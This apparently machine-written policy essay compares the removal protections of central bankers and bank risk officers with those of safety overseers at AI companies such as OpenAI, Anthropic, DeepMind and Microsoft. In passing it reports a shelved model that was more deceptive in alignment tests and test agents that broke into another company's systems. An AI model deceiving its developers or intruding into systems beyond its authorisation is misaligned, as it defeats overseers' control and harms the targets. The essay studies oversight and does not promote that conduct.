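EU banking law instead limits who can dismiss the officer, not the reasons for dismissal. Under a 2013 directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from its "management body in its supervisory function". In Germany this is the supervisory board, which is separate from the executives. In a bank with a single board, it means the non-executive directors. The head of risk must also have direct access to this body when necessary. A 2024 revision extends the protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

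Executives who want to take more risk therefore cannot dismiss the risk officer by themselves. But the directive does not list acceptable grounds for dismissal, so the directors may approve one for any reason that employment law permits. The protection depends on the directors' willingness to disagree with the chief executive.

A British case from before the directive shows how much depends on that. Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large bank, warned that it was selling loans and other products too aggressively. He lost his job in late 2004. According to Moore, the chief executive dismissed him for his warnings and gave the post to a sales manager who had never worked in risk management. The bank said the change was part of a reorganisation, and a review by KPMG, its auditor, supported the bank. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008. Under the directive, Moore's removal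 would have needed the non-executive directors' approval, but the bank's explanation might well have persuaded them to give it.

The best-known statistical evidence on risk officers comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013). The paper uses an index of how strong and independent risk management was at large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The index covers whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also includes how often the board's risk committee met and whether its independent directors had banking experience.

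Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the crisis. Tail risk is roughly how far a bank's shares fall on its worst days. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next year.

None of these items measures protection from dismissal. A risk officer could get a top score even if the chief executive can dismiss them at any time. High pay, like unvested shares, could even make the threat of dismissal more effective. So the study supports giving risk officers high status and an attentive board committee, but it is not evidence for or against a rule on dismissal.

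Even the link with status may not be causal. A cautious chief executive is likely both to hire a strong risk officer and to make fewer dangerous loans, and using the previous year's score does not fully solve this problem. Researchers could study dismissal more directly by comparing how long risk officers stayed at banks before and after the EU directive's rule took effect, particularly in the year after an officer had opposed a profitable line of business. Researchers would need records of those disputes, which banks rarely publish.

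## What protects safety overseers inside AI companies, and has it held?

As of late 2026, none of the overseers described below has both the power to stop a release and a published rule limiting the reasons for dismissing them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest veto, but a board that includes the chief executive decides who sits on it. Anthropic's trustees are harder to remove, but they cannot block a release themselves. Legal authority can also be too weak to make a decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days.

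### OpenAI: a committee with a veto

OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity still controls it. In October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

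The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, allowed the change on conditions. Several conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, not the company. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. When the company's directors decide a safety question, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

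The Foundation's board appoints the committee's members and can replace them, and the conditions do not restrict its reasons for doing so. The seven-step dismissal scale for central bank governors also works for companies if the chief executive replaces the executive branch and the board or shareholders replace the legislature. The committee scores 0.33 on this scale because the board can remove its members at its discretion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has only one vote on the Foundation's board, but most of the board's other members are also directors of the company, so they are responsible for the company's commercial results too.

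OpenAI cannot change these conditions alone, which makes them more secure than an ordinary company policy. But it can ask the two attorneys general to relax them, and a critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI did so to make its shares easier to sell to the public.

The committee depends for its information on an internal Safety Advisory Group, which has much less protection and scores 0.00. The group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. Caputo (2024) pointed out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the chief executive chose the group's members after consulting the board, that membership rotated every year, and that the rules did not protect anyone from removal. If the group decided that a risk was not real, the board might never learn enough to disagree. OpenAI revised the rules in April 2025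 but still left the final release decision to the chief executive or a delegate, though the committee can reverse it.

### Anthropic: a trust that chooses directors

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trust agreement was secret until Anthropic filed it with the share-offering documents on 26 October, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

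According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, although one of the four seats needs additional approval. The trustees fill their own vacancies by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms.

A trustee can therefore lose the post within a year without having done anything wrong, but fellow trustees, not the chief executive, make that decision. If non-renewal counts as removal, the trustees score 0.67, the value for overseers whose own board can dismiss them at its discretion. In July 2026 the trust appointed as a trustee Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose seat on the Fed's board was far more secure than his new post.

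Only one of the five original trustees from 2023, Neil Buddy Shah, was still listed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is high turnover for three years, but it is not evidence of pressure. One trustee, for example, left to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

Directors chosen by the trust held a majority on Anthropic's board for only about a month. Kingston quotes Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that they had become a majority. One of these four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, which left three directors on each side. Nobody had taken the majority away from the trust, which had left the seat empty. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a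 tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

Reports differ on whether the trust can block company decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes a power to block important ones. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) cites a passage in the filing under which the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right, because the trust acts through the directors it elects. Before the share offering, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to another party. This gave the trustees time to ask the directors they had elected to object.

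### Who can overrule the trust?

In 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who helped design it (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The public offering changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders now share a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote but does not let them choose the trust's directors. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

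Employees other than the founders vote through their own class of stock, which carries votes on only a few matters and which they lose if they join a competitor. If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust is held mainly by people who work at the company and whose pay depends on it. Outside investors might have been no better, but they would not have been subject to the trust's oversight day to day.

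The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire. The trust could therefore become much stronger over time. But for the next few years, which may be the important ones, it has to work alongside founders who can outvote every public shareholder.

### The officer with a stake in the company

Anthropic also has a responsible scaling officer, whose job is closer to that of a safety lead. Under its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive must approve major training and release decisions, and the officer reports serious breaches to the board. The policy does not give the officer a fixed term or restrict the grounds for removal, so the post scores 0.00.

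Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is one of the seven founders, which makes him much harder to remove than that score implies but also makes him an insider. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price of $88.91 that Zinner gives for 20 November. Although the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, Kaplan still has a very large financial interest in the company he oversees, unlike a trustee who holds no equity.

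Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the trust. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Kaplan defended the change, arguing that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. He may well be right, but the change shows how a company can reduce what an overseer can enforce while leaving the overseer in place, much as governments sometimes rewrite a central bank's goals instead of dismissing the governor. California law now makes such changes a little harder by requiring large developers that materially change their safety frameworks to publish the new version, with their reasons, within 30 days.

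### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

At Google DeepMind, internal councils, including the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety Council, review the most dangerous capabilities. Under the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level needs approval from the appropriate governance body before general release. Google has not published how it chooses or removes council members. British employment law protects many DeepMind staff from unfair dismissal, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a council seat.

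DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for several years for a separate legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Any protection that Google's parent company, Alphabet, offered today would depend on its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of the shareholder votes.

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 leaves the final decision on a high-risk model to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. The chief executive can replace any of them. In September 2026, the company published a draft code that forbids its models to resist shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues say this is the right rule for the models, but ask who controls the shutdown switch and who decides to use it.

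Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major releases. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior review. The company first denied this when The New York Times asked about it in 2024, then confirmed it. Microsoft could run the test without asking the board, so it didn't need to remove any of the board's members.

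The table summarises the published rules. A company that has published nothing about removal is scored as if management can replace the overseer at will.

| Overseer | Appointed by | Removed by, and grounds | Who can change the rule | What it can stop | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Same board, no limit on grounds | OpenAI, with the attorneys general | Any release | 0.33 |
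| OpenAI, Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive | Chief executive, no limit on grounds | Company leadership | Nothing, it recommends | 0.00 |
| Anthropic, trustees | Other trustees | Other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | Founders with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Nothing directly | 0.67 |
| Anthropic, responsible scaling officer | Not public | No limit on grounds | Board, after consulting the trust | Releases, jointly with the chief executive | 0.00 |
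| Google DeepMind, safety councils | Not public | Not public | Google | Release of the most dangerous models | 0.00 |
| Microsoft, governance executives | Management | Management, no limit on grounds | Microsoft | Release of high-risk models | 0.00 |

None of these overseers scores as high as 0.83, where for-cause protection begins. Higher scores also don't correspond to more power. The trustees have the best protection in the table but are two steps away from a release decision, because they choose directors who supervise the executives who make it.

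### Five days in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power than any other overseer at a leading AI company. Its six members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. A majority could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat or vote.

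In October, Toner published a research paper comparing OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman objected, and Toner later said that he had misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. The board said publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.

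Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. They had no legal power to require it, but OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Murati also wanted him back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there.

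By Monday, most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal, which he had voted for. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

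### Why did the board's legal power fail?

Nobody overturned the dismissal in court or found a fault in the board's procedure. Although the board could remove one person, it could not stop others from leaving for an employer that had the money, the computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this changed the decision. Suppose that replacing Altman was worth 20 units to OpenAI's mission if the staff stayed, and that the loss of the entire staff to Microsoft, where the board would have no say over their work, cost the mission 50. If a share f of them left, dismissal was worth it only if

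20 > 50f

which means that fewer than 40 per cent could leave. The letter carried the names of about 91 per cent. At that point even a director who was certain that Altman should go had a reason to bring him back. Central bankers do not face this problem, because a finance minister who loses an argument about interest rates cannot take the central bank's staff to a rival institution and set the rate there.

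The board also made mistakes that a better procedure might have prevented. It gave employees no evidence, so they heard the case for Altman and almost nothing against him. It also had not made sure that its interim chief executive would support the decision. It is hard to know how much these mistakes mattered. Some employees might have accepted a documented explanation, but the share sale would have been at risk in any case.

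Altman's supporters, however, think that a few directors with little experience of running a company nearly destroyed it, and that the staff provided a check that the charter lacked. A law firm's review, whose conclusions OpenAI published in March 2024, found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board removed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore better evidence of how much authority a board has over a popular chief executive than of what happens when an overseer blocks a model.

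The 2025 conditions leave in place the pressures that decided the 2023 dispute. Employees can still leave, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new company when OpenAI created it. But the conditions let the Safety and Security Committee delay a single model without dismissing anybody, and a delay of a few weeks is much less likely than a dismissal to set off a revolt.

OpenAI's founders and staff had no legal right to overrule the board in 2023, but they did so by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic's rules let its founders and staff overrule the trust by voting. A vote is more orderly, and employees would keep their jobs whatever the result. But in that case, the trust would probably lose a serious conflict with the company's leadership if most employees sided with the leadership, as they did at OpenAI.

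### Dismissals with a disputed reason

Below board level, clear cases of a company dismissing someone for a safety objection are rare, partly because the company and the former employee usually disagree about the reason.

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The company said he had leaked information. He said the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and he said managers told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

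In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led the team that writes rules for how people may use its products. She had opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

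Outsiders cannot tell who is right in either case because at-will employment meant OpenAI did not have to prove its reason to anybody. A for-cause rule would have required evidence of the leak or the discrimination, and good evidence would have cleared the company of suspicion.

### Reassignments and closed teams

Companies more often moved overseers or dissolved their teams. In 2023, OpenAI announced that its Superalignment team would get 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team together, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team and described this as integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

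That October, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for very capable AI, left to work and publish independently. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team. In February 2026 it also closed the Mission Alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The company called this a routine reorganisation, and Achiam spoke well of his new role. Even if the reasons given in both cases were honest, a safety team that management can close at any time is no more secure than an agency whose minister can abolish it.

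OpenAI's head of preparedness, who oversees testing for catastrophic risks, probably has the job closest to a central bank governor's. Aleksander Madry got the job in October 2023. OpenAI moved him to a research project in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to other work by mid-2025. The company hired a third head in February 2026. The job therefore changed hands twice in about 2.3 years, or nearly 0.9 times a year, which is about as often as Argentina changed its central bank governors between 1950 and 1989.

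The comparison is somewhat unfair because two changes are too few to give a reliable turnover rate, managers at fast-growing companies change jobs often, and neither man is known to have lost the post over a decision. Still, someone who expects to hold a job for a year or so is in a weak position to insist on a standard whose benefits may take longer to appear.

Other overseers left by choice. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by October 2024. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Coxon worked on training models, not on safety, so his case is better evidence about morale than about the protection of overseers. Resignations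 like these get a few days of news coverage, and then the company fills the vacancy.

Exit terms can also make losing a job more expensive without changing anyone's formal protection from dismissal. In May 2024, Vox revealed that under OpenAI's exit documents, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused, although he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have existed, and the company released former employees from it.

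### A model that OpenAI did not release

Safety objections can succeed without any of these protections. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

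This set the company back while it was competing closely with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, rather than releasing the original a few weeks later under the same name. That month, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Jain's case does not show that removal protection is unnecessary, because no public evidence suggests that Altman wanted to release the model over her objection. If he agreed with her, she faced almost no risk of dismissal for blocking it, and an unprotected overseer in that position can act as freely as a protected one. He was also likely to agree. He had said publicly that September that progress was too fast, and agents in OpenAI's tests had recently broken into another company's systems, so releasing a deceptive model would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous.

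We would learn more from a case in which a chief executive badly wanted a release, the overseer refused, and both kept their positions. No such case at a leading AI company is public. Such conflicts may be rare, companies may settle them quietly, or overseers who expect to lose may not start them.

### Who could end the evaluators' access?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made promises to outside evaluators that would address part of this problem, because an evaluator with an employee's access could see disputes that the public cannot. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with embedded evaluators even if its competitors don't, but he doesn't expect it to act alone on its other proposals for slowing down.

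"Permanent" access might mean that a particular evaluator keeps access until both sides agree to end it, or only that the company will always have some evaluator on its premises. Under the second reading, executives could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one and still keep the promise. Trustees and directors can also be replaced by compliant successors, but this problem arises more easily with evaluators because a company can choose among several evaluation organisations that want its business.

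Neither company has published contract terms that settle who may end the access or for what reasons. Unless a contract says otherwise, the company can end it, and the evaluators score 0.00. In practice, the decision may fall to quite junior staff. A security team can suspend an account within minutes of a suspected leak, and if the investigation takes a month, the evaluator may not get to test the model before its release. The company can also limit testing without suspending anyone by delivering the model late, as METR, a non-profit evaluator, suggested when it noted in 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

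A public promise has some force. Employees and journalists would notice if an evaluator lost access, and Anthropic's new shareholders could sue if the company misled them about something important to its value. These risks give a company reason not to end an evaluator's access, but they do not restore that access once it has ended.

### Why whistleblower laws don't protect the post

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct legal protection for AI safety staff in the United States. It covers frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way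 to report such dangers internally.

The law's rules on proof are fairly favorable to employees. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, so an employee may not have to wait years for help.

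But the law protects employees for reporting problems, and an overseer's main job is to make decisions, such as whether to approve a model. Suppose a safety lead refuses to approve a model because it failed a test, and the company transfers the lead to another department. If the lead had not reported a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, the statute may not apply. Many reasonable objections concern risks below its threshold for catastrophe, which is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

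If a safety lead wins a retaliation case, a court could order the company to restore their old job. But SB 53 does not give that job the power to stop a release, so management could still give the final decision to someone else. Outside evaluators have less protection because the law's whistleblower section covers employees.

European law is broader on both points. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it forbids retaliation by suspension, demotion or transfer of duties, which are the usual ways around a rule against dismissal. But it still protects only people who report a breach of the law, so it does not protect an overseer for blocking a model that they consider too dangerous but the company may lawfully release.

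## How far does the comparison with central banks hold, and who checks a protected overseer?

A central bank governor has advantages that most AI safety overseers lack. The public can see the results of monetary policy, investors often object when a government attacks the bank, and the governor has a direct role in setting interest rates. Bank supervisors, who decide what risks individual banks may take, have fewer of these advantages, so they are a closer match. But the case for making supervisors independent is more disputed, and protecting the wrong person does harm.

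### A prevented accident leaves no figures

Inflation figures come out every month, so the public can compare them with the target and see within a few years if a central bank is too lax. But if an AI overseer blocks a model, nobody finds out whether the model would have caused harm.

Even a long record without accidents is only weak evidence that an overseer is careful. Suppose the chance of a serious accident each year is 1 per cent under a careful overseer and 5 per cent under a careless one. A company starts out thinking its overseer is equally likely to be careful or careless, then sees five years without an accident. The chance of that is 95 per cent under a careful overseer and 77 per cent under a careless one, so the company should be only 55 per cent confident that its overseer is careful. After twenty years without an accident, it should be about 70 per cent confident.

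Eijffinger and de Haan argue that accountability for central banks should include the ability to sanction them if they miss the objectives in their mandates. People can rarely show that an AI overseer has missed an objective, unless the overseer approved a model that then caused an accident. This makes it hard to prove that a bad overseer should go, and it also makes a good one easy to dismiss. An overseer who expects punishment only for accidents has a reason to refuse approval whenever they are in doubt.

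Reviewers can still check whether the overseer followed the test results available at the time and whether its reasons for a block make sense. This is a weaker check than an inflation figure, because the reviewers also have to rely on judgement.

### Investors may be on the other side

President Trump's attacks on the Fed in 2025 made Wall Street uncomfortable even where it wanted lower interest rates, Fortune (2025) reports. EconoFact's *The Risks of Politicizing the Federal Reserve* (2026) reports that the criminal investigation of the Fed's chair in January 2026 drew objections from all the former chairs, members of Congress, the financial community and monetary authorities abroad. Investors dislike such attacks because inflation reduces the value of their bonds.

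Investors' displeasure does not always save a central banker's job, but it does at least make the dismissal financially costly. The Turkish lira fell by around 15 per cent at one point after Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal in 2021, and Erdoğan still did not bring him back.

An AI company's investors may have the opposite interest, because they earn more if a compliant successor approves a model sooner. In 2023, OpenAI's investors pressed for the chief executive's return rather than supporting the board that had dismissed him. Investors might react differently after an expensive accident, or if courts made companies pay for the harm their models cause. Until then, an overseer cannot rely on a fall in the share price for protection.

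### Many overseers control neither the decision nor the information

A central bank's governor and rate-setting committee can change the interest rate by voting. The bank's economists make their own forecasts, mostly from data that the government cannot easily withhold. But many AI overseers can only advise, and they depend on insiders for access to the model and for the computing power and staff needed for testing.

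Bank supervisors also needed information from the institutions they oversaw, and legislators gave them powers to get it. An American law of 1864 let the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, send in an examiner who could question a bank's officers under oath. The president could dismiss the Comptroller but had to give the Senate reasons. The Comptroller therefore had strong powers to get information but weak protection from removal. An AI safety overseer who cannot see test results would probably benefit more from the power to get them than from a rule against removal without cause.

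### Bank supervision is a closer comparison

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, argued in an April 2026 speech, *Central bank independence*, that independence is harder to define for financial stability than for monetary policy. The case for delegation is the same in principle, because governments want a stable financial system but are tempted to relax standards to get more lending and growth. But Bailey called the delegation "a less robust contract" in practice, because no single number measures financial stability and success means that no crisis occurs.

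Supervisors' decisions also affect private interests more directly. A change in interest rates affects the whole economy, while a supervisor tells a particular bank to do something it doesn't want to do. Bailey finds that this brings more lobbying, most of all over rules for individual firms. The rules are essential as a set, but each is easy to attack because it may not look essential on its own. Lobbying also grows as the last crisis recedes. When Bailey once quoted the economist Hyman Minsky's warning that people come to believe in a new era as a crisis fades, a listener suggested retiring the warning.

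Carolyn Wilkins, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, compared the two jobs in a May 2026 presentation also titled *Central bank independence*. She noted that losses from weak supervision can surface years later, which tempts supervisors to delay action against a troubled bank. An AI overseer faces a similar temptation if a model's faults are likely to appear only after the overseer has changed jobs.

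Bailey's proposed remedy is to give central banks one overall objective, the value of money. Price stability would protect what money can buy, and financial stability would protect people's confidence that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. AI safety has no common measure as simple as this. An AI overseer's mandate could name particular dangers, such as models that help people make biological weapons, but a general duty to keep AI safe would be at least as vague as the financial stability objective that worries Bailey.

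### Should supervisors be independent at all?

Christina Parajon Skinner, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, thinks that they should not be. Skinner, in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, argues that the Fed's supervisors exercise executive power and that the president should be able to remove those he disagrees with. She gives five differences from monetary policy:

- Supervisors can coerce, with penalties and bans from the industry.
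- Their mandates, such as keeping banks "safe and sound", are vague, so Congress cannot easily tell when they have gone too far.
- Many of their standards come from international committees whose negotiations Congress does not see.
- Supervision already tends to follow the president's agenda, whereas good monetary policy often requires doing what is unpopular.
- A single official leads it, while a committee of twelve sets interest rates.

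Kevin Warsh, whom Trump later chose to lead the Fed, had also argued that the Fed's independence should not extend to bank supervision. DeLong's *Does the Federal Reserve Deserve Deference as a Bank Regulator?* calls this distinction "weird".

Most of Skinner's points apply to an AI regulator with the power to block models, because it would coerce companies, its mandate could easily be vague, and one person might lead it. The points apply less to a safety lead inside a company, who has no state power.

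But the fourth point can also support the opposite conclusion. If supervision changes with each president, banks can wait for a friendlier one. Independence is supposed to solve this commitment problem. Sowerbutts (2025), in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, notes that rules on mortgages and consumer credit tend to be looser before elections, and that political influence on weak supervisors contributed to banking crises in South Korea and Japan in the 1990s.

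Some evidence also suggests that independent supervisors do better. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2025) scores the rules for supervisors in 98 countries from 1999 to 2019, covering appointment and removal, freedom to write rules, and budgets. A one-unit rise in its independence index was associated with a 0.4 percentage point lower share of bad loans at the country's banks. An index of central bank independence did not show the same relationship, so the result is not just a by-product of good monetary institutions. The benefits were larger where the central bank was also the supervisor.

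The study could not test whether independence prevents banking crises, because they are too rare. That is a serious gap for anyone applying the study to AI, where the main concern is rare disasters. Its index, like the central bank indices, combines protection from removal with many other factors.

In *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two?* (2025), Daniel Tarullo, who ran the Fed's regulatory work after the 2008 crisis, makes a more practical objection to Skinner's position. He points out that the same governors vote on both interest rates and bank rules. If a president could dismiss a governor over bank rules but not over interest rates, a court would have to work out which disagreement was the real reason, and often it could not. The threat of dismissal alone may be enough to make an official step down. Michael Barr said in November 2024 that he would serve as the Fed's head of supervision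 until July 2026. Less than two months later he gave up that role, though not his seat on the board, saying that a long legal fight would distract the Fed.

A company would have the same problem if it protected a safety lead's release decisions but could still dismiss the lead at will as a manager. It could always say that it dismissed the lead over their work as a manager.

Skinner's argument is partly about the US Constitution, and after the Supreme Court's ruling in the Slaughter case, her legal position is strong for most regulators. As policy advice, her argument is most convincing about vague mandates. An overseer who may block a model for any reason that seems good to them is hard to hold to account and a poor candidate for strong protection, which is much better suited to one who may block a model only if it fails a published test.

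### Who defends an independent central bank?

Adam Posen, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubted that laws alone make central banks independent. His *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) argued that independence lasts where an organised group wants low inflation and will defend the central bank when fighting inflation becomes painful. He thought this group was usually the financial sector. Banks lose money from unexpected inflation, understand monetary policy and talk regularly to the officials who make it.

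Posen built an index of how effectively each country's financial sector could oppose inflation. Countries scored higher if one bank could combine businesses such as lending and insurance, if the central bank did not supervise banks, and if the country was federal. They scored lower if many parties shared the seats in the legislature. In 17 advanced economies between 1950 and 1989, countries that scored one standard deviation higher tended to have legal independence scores about 0.10 higher and annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. After Posen controlled for this index, legal independence had no detectable link with inflation. The pattern was similar but weaker when he added 15 developing countries.

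The index measures conditions that should help banks lobby, not whether they did. Federal countries, for example, also have more politicians who can block a change in the law. *The Politics of Central Bank Independence* (Fernández-Albertos, 2015) describes several studies that attribute independence to such divisions of power. De Haan and van 't Hag (1995) found only limited support for an earlier version of Posen's argument.

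Britain is an awkward case for Posen. The Conservatives, whose supporters included much of the financial sector, resisted giving the Bank of England control of interest rates. Labour, a party with roots in the trade unions, granted it. *Epistemic Communities and the Diffusion of Ideas* attributes the reform to monetary experts who convinced Labour's chancellor that independence would help the party win elections. Both accounts could be right, because this one explains why a government granted independence, while Posen's is more about why independence survives.

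Recent American experience suggests that support from the financial sector helps protect a central bank but is not enough. Investors and former Fed chairs objected to the attacks on the Federal Reserve, but Brookings' *Challenges to independence* called the response in Congress limited. Good Authority's *The Federal Reserve is still playing defense* argues that public support for the Fed works through Congress, because Congress wrote the law that governs it. A commentary on interest.co.nz warns that central bankers can no longer count on deep support from conservatives.

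Bailey (2026) argues in *The institutional form of independent central banks* that relying on one group is also wrong in principle. He thinks support should come from society as a whole, because a central bank that becomes identified with one interest loses the reason for its independence. He may be right about legitimacy, but broad support is usually less well organised than support from a bankers' association.

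### Who might defend an AI overseer?

The AI industry is the obvious wealthy and well-informed group, but the overseer restrains it. Posen expected banks to support a central bank less if it also supervised them, because they would spend their effort on weakening its powers. His evidence was mixed. In the advanced economies, inflation was lower where the central bank did not supervise banks, but those central banks were not clearly more independent in law.

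Employees know the most and can threaten to leave, but many own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 employees used that threat against the board. A rival company might defend strict oversight if it feared that one firm's accident would bring severe rules for everyone, but it would also benefit from a competitor's delay, so others might doubt its motives.

Insurers have money at stake and experience in judging risks, but they can refuse to cover AI accidents, whereas a bank cannot opt out of its own country's inflation. Business customers such as hospitals and banks may be the most promising defenders of an overseer. A faulty model would harm them directly, they deal with the AI company constantly, and they can switch to a competitor. But they also want better models quickly, so they would probably defend an overseer who prevents failures in their own systems more readily than one worried about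 harm to strangers.

The public as a whole has the most to gain from avoiding a disaster, but each person has little reason to spend time on who runs a safety committee. Advocacy groups and legislators can partly make up for this. None of these groups yet combines the motive, knowledge and access that Posen saw in bankers, so an AI overseer would depend more on courts and written rules than a central bank governor does.

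### Protection can keep the wrong person in office

Protecting overseers from removal also makes it harder for a good chief executive to remove a bad overseer. An overseer may be incompetent, may have come to favour the company or some other interest, or may refuse to approve models that are safe enough. A rule that allows removal only for misconduct or incapacity does not cover poor judgement, which is also very hard to prove because there is so little data on prevented accidents.

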